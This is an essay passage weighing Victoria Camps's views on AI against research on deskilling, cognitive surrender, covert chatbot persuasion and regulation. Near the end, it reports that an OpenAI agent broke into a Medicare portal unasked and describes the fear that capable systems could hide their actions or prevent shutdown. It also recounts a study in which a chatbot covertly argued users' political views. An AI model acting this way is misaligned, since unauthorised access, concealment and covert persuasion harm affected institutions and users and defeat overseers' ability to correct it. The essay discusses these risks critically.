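The obvious objection is that human judgement is often poor. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram to miss fewer cancers, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* still lists diagnostic consistency as a problem in screening. In a study of 115,973 British mammograms, Google's system caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%, though the system raised slightly more false alarms. The researchers followed the women for 39 months, so these figures are not comparable with the Swedish ones. Ethics committees are harder to test, but there is little reason to think they are more consistent. Language models can also now write well about particular cases. A good model's response to the notes on the 72-year-old woman would very likely include the question of who could look after her husband.

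Daniel Innerarity, a political philosopher at the University of the Basque Country, argues in UOC's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence* that machines lack common sense, which he defines as the ability to grasp the context of a situation and cope with incomplete information. In his example, migrants who knew little Dutch made a mistake, and a Dutch benefits algorithm treated it as fraud. He says a human would have understood at once. Camps chaired the jury that gave a prize to his book *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (Innerarity, 2025), but that does not mean she shares his arguments.

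The reply works against the Dutch system but much less well against current models. These models routinely fill in unstated context, so Innerarity's claim that machines need everything spelled out is no longer true. The better worry is that they sometimes fill it in badly, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into the Medicare portal. Innerarity is also generous to officials, who can apply a rule as mechanically as a program.

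Cortina grants that people are biased but replies that systems are too, though less visibly. That was certainly true for Wysocki. But researchers can run a system on 100,000 old cases and look for groups it treats worse, which nobody can do with a committee. When they did this with Google's system, they found no systematic disparities.

Camps's own writing offers a different reply, which accepts the premise. Her book *Elogio de la duda* ("In Praise of Doubt") treats doubt as a starting point for analysis and decisions, according to the Víctor Grífols i Lucas Foundation's notice of the book. In an interview about it, quoted by the Spanish sceptics' association ARP-SAPC, she says that we know things by halves, often make mistakes and have to check and correct what we think we know. On this view human error is a reason to deliberate with others, but it is an equally good reason to consult a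 machine. If the machine's opinion usually turns out to be the best one offered, human error becomes a reason to defer to the machine.

Her account of Aristotle makes this problem worse. In *Breve historia de la ética* she follows the scholar Pierre Aubenque, who connects practical judgement with the limits of human knowledge. We have to be prudent because we do not know for certain which means are best. Plato's philosopher king would have known, and would not have needed opinions, but Camps observes that no such king exists. If ignorance were the only reason for practical judgement, people would need less of it as machines' predictions improved.

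An Aristotelian could still appeal to character and say that a model that cares about nothing is at best clever. This is a fair reason to check a model's goals, but it doesn't show that the model's advice is bad, since a vain and selfish doctor can give good advice.

The most convincing reply is based on autonomy. The woman has the right to refuse because it is her life, even if a model could predict more accurately than she can which choice she will regret. This supports letting people make decisions about their own lives, but it is a much weaker reason to rely on human judgement in decisions about others. An official who wrongly rejects a benefits claim cannot defend himself this way, because the decision is not about his own life. The claimant might reasonably prefer a program that makes fewer mistakes, provided that a person has to read her appeal and can overturn the result.

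## How could automation weaken autonomy, and what does Camps want done?

The right to make one's own decisions is worth less to people who have stopped making them. Camps thinks digital systems can encourage people to stop in three ways. First, they impose one way of doing things, as when a website determines how people search. She told Delgado that this affects learning. Second, they profile people and create new needs in them, mostly without their noticing. Third, people who deal with machines stop bothering to reason.

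She offers only everyday examples for these claims. But they are partly about how people behave, so researchers can test them, and a few recent studies come close.

### Negative and positive freedom

In *La sociedad de la desconfianza* ("The Society of Distrust", 2025), Camps distinguishes negative freedom, which is doing whatever one wants within the law, from positive freedom, which is choosing in order to improve oneself and society. She explained in Ara's *Being free is not doing whatever you want* (2025) that freedom in the moral sense means building one's own personality rather than accepting one from outside influences.

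Isaiah Berlin made a similar distinction famous in 1958, though he defined negative freedom as the absence of interference by others. He also warned that rulers could coerce people in the name of positive freedom by claiming to know what their better selves wanted. This warning mostly doesn't apply to Camps, because she wants people to ask for themselves what they should do, but it is still somewhat relevant because she also wants the law to set more limits, at least on public insults.

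Having more options increases negative freedom but not necessarily positive freedom. Camps writes in the prologue that digital technology has greatly expanded the ways people can relate to one another, but that this doesn't mean they communicate better or take others more into account. Someone with thousands of films available who watches whatever comes on next makes hardly any choices. Camps told Delgado that people live in a very individualised world yet make few decisions, because they go along with whatever is offered to them as a new need.

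This argument can be taken too far, because nobody can deliberate about everything. A person who doesn't care much about films loses little by letting a platform pick one, but the loss is serious when people stop choosing their friends, work or politics.

Her complaint about websites is different, because a site that allows only one way of searching takes options away and so limits even negative freedom. Morente Parra (2021) asks more broadly whether the liberty of the private individual is still possible in a digital society.

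### Influence that goes unnoticed

Outside researchers can rarely change what a commercial platform does to its users, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For four weeks, 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for ordinary tasks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued with some of them about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It opposed whatever view the person already held, but only when the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

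The covert campaign moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, though the true effect could be zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. The researchers measured that larger shift right after the conversation, so some of it may have faded.

The effect was small partly because people seldom saw the covert message. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, 40% of the group never encountered it. But low exposure can't be the whole explanation, because people whose earlier chats had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and they were no more persuaded. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did and was less willing to keep using it.

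These results are evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change a population's political opinions by altering a chatbot's instructions. They are much less informative about commercial profiling, which was Camps's actual complaint. A chatbot's hidden opinion can affect users only when the subject comes up, whereas a shop's search page is always about buying things. The shop also doesn't need to change anyone's convictions, since it can decide which products appear first. And an effect too small for any customer to care about could be worth a great deal to a company with a hundred million customers.

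None of this shows that profiling creates needs. The experiment is at least a reason to be more cautious about assuming that a company has great influence over people because it holds a lot of data about them.

Whether an influence respects people is also a separate question from how effective it is. The open conversation changed far more minds than the covert campaign, but on Camps's view it is less objectionable, because people could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and could argue back. The covert campaign tried to bypass people's judgement, which is the kind of wrong she describes even when it fails. The experiment therefore doesn't undermine her moral objection to hidden influence, though it also doesn't support the idea that such influence is powerful.

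### Reasoning and skill

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) partly answers Camps's question about who takes the trouble to reason with machines. It reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles that tempt the solver into a quick wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call adopting a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

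Trusting the chatbot may have been reasonable. Chatbots usually get such puzzles right, and nobody had warned the participants that this one was rigged. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the research from the university where Shaw and Nave work, accepts that deferring can be rational where AI is more accurate. Participants overrode bad advice much more often when the researchers paid them for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback, although bad advice still lowered their scores. So people seem to reason more when they have something to gain by it.

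Evidence from schools and universities gives more support to Camps's worry about learning. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records from an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and did not change detectably among fifth-graders, who are about ten.

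In a separate placement test, students also got faster at word problems when nobody was watching, but not under supervision. Supervised students got worse at word problems they were supposed to have learned already. Their odds of answering correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems, though the margin of error runs from 2% to 44%. The researchers could not see who had used AI, but it is hard to think of another explanation for all of these patterns.

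Camps described to Delgado a harm caused by systems that impose one way of doing things, whereas these students probably learned less because they skipped the practice. The study is therefore closer to her worry that people stop reasoning than to her complaint about uniformity.

It is harder to tell whether people lose a skill they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn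 into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

A fall of that size matters for patients, but the software may not have caused it. The study compared two periods, so another change between them could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

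Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. They may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the patients or the workload may have changed. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The later group included more men, which should have raised the rate because men have more adenomas.

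A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of similar software. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Beginners found more while they had the software, but afterwards their results were not clearly different from those at the start. This trial also has weaknesses, since all the doctors went through the phases in the same order and some beginners did few examinations in the last one.

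*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, also calls that study's results reassuring. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study.

So there is only thin evidence that experienced specialists lose their skills, but considerably better evidence that learners fail to acquire them. Camps's Aristotelian view of habit would lead us to expect this, because a doctor with decades of practice already has a habit to fall back on, while a student who pastes every problem into a chatbot never forms one.

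### Regulation, restraint and refusal

Camps told Delgado that governments and "supra-governments", such as the European Union, need to regulate AI. When UOC asked her about existing rules in October 2024, she said the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles of 2022 was perhaps the most significant. She values it as a guide for more specific laws, and it does have that role. Her choice was slightly odd, though, because the declaration is a statement of principles and the EU's binding AI Act had come into force two months earlier. The Act bans some manipulative systems that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, a problem close to the one she complains about.

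Camps wants self-regulation (*autorregulación*) as well as law. She means limits that people set on their own conduct without being forced to, whereas companies often use the term for rules that an industry writes for itself to avoid legislation. Her example of a lack of self-regulation is politicians who feel free to swear in parliament because no law forbids it. She thinks religion used to teach people to control their desires, though in the wrong way, and that nothing has replaced it.

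Self-regulation sometimes means refusing a technology altogether. Camps does not use social networks, and she knows professionals who have never owned a mobile phone. She thinks people should be able to say no to things even if everybody else has them, because their decisions would then be more their own.

The obvious objection to refusal is that people often have to use the systems with the most power over their lives. Refusal is much harder for a warehouse worker who gets his shifts through an app than for a retired professor. Someone claiming benefits cannot opt out of the software that assesses the claim, and a patient usually doesn't choose what software the hospital runs. Restraint can still protect people from technologies they could do without.

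Camps doesn't discuss this objection, but her support for regulation partly answers it. Where people cannot refuse a system, the law can limit what it does to them. The law could also make refusal possible, for example by requiring public offices to keep the option of dealing with a person, though Camps names no specific rule of this kind. This answer is therefore incomplete, and it relies mostly on governments, which are themselves keen users of these systems.

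People who are free to restrain themselves may still need help doing so. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had let an AI assistant answer one question also handed over the next one 69.7% of the time. When the system gave them feedback on their own thinking, the rate fell to 55.9%. So self-regulation depends partly on how companies design their products, which regulators can influence.

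Camps's other remedy is education. She writes in the prologue that pupils already handle devices better than many of their teachers, so schools should teach good use rather than technique. Pupils need to learn to defend themselves and to tell what is acceptable from what may be harmful. She scorns the idea that they will learn this spontaneously. She told Delgado that putting a problem in front of a young person and asking "And you, what do you think?" does not teach critical thinking, because critical thinking takes habits that people learn from those around them.

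Some evidence suggests that the effect of AI on people's independent performance depends on how they use it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people practise fractions with or without a chatbot, then tested everyone without it. In their second experiment, which had better controls, people who had practised with the chatbot solved 71% of the test problems, compared with 77% for those who had practised without it. Chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the chatbot.

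People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated, although the groups had done about equally well on an earlier test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that AI can help people learn when it supports their understanding instead of letting them bypass the task. Schools could teach pupils this difference, but pupils with homework due soon will still be tempted to ask for the answer.

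### Catastrophic risk

Camps writes that dystopian futures distract people from the here and now. She has in mind social networks where users try to destroy one another instead of conversing, and fake news that nobody can tell from the truth. She told UOC that people should avoid catastrophic thinking and be realistic.

Her belief that AI does only what people program it to do can no longer support this advice. The Medicare break-in, which Information Age reported in 2026, is a good reason to take loss of control seriously now, because nobody had asked OpenAI's agent to break in and the company documented the incident only weeks later.

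The harm was minor, but a more capable system could do far more damage in the same way. An AI system can get out of control just by pursuing a goal in ways its developers did not intend and do not notice in time, without hating anyone or wanting to rebel. This is more likely if people stop reasoning, as Camps fears, because somebody has to check what these systems do. Shaw and Nave found that people often accept wrong answers without much scrutiny.

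The two sides agree on more than Camps's remarks suggest. Both want people to act prudently, and both can support regulation. Attending to one danger probably does not require neglecting the other, since a regulator with the power to inspect AI systems could look for both manipulation and dangerous behaviour.

Camps and those who worry about loss of control disagree about whether people will be able to correct their mistakes. Camps told UOC that continuous assessment is very important and that the priority should be to monitor and control problems as they arise. This is sensible for most technologies, and it more or less worked for the Medicare portal, where OpenAI eventually found the break-in and Australia could respond. But those who worry about loss of control think a sufficiently capable system might hide what it had done or prevent anyone from switching it off. If they are right, the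 safeguards have to be in place before such a system runs.
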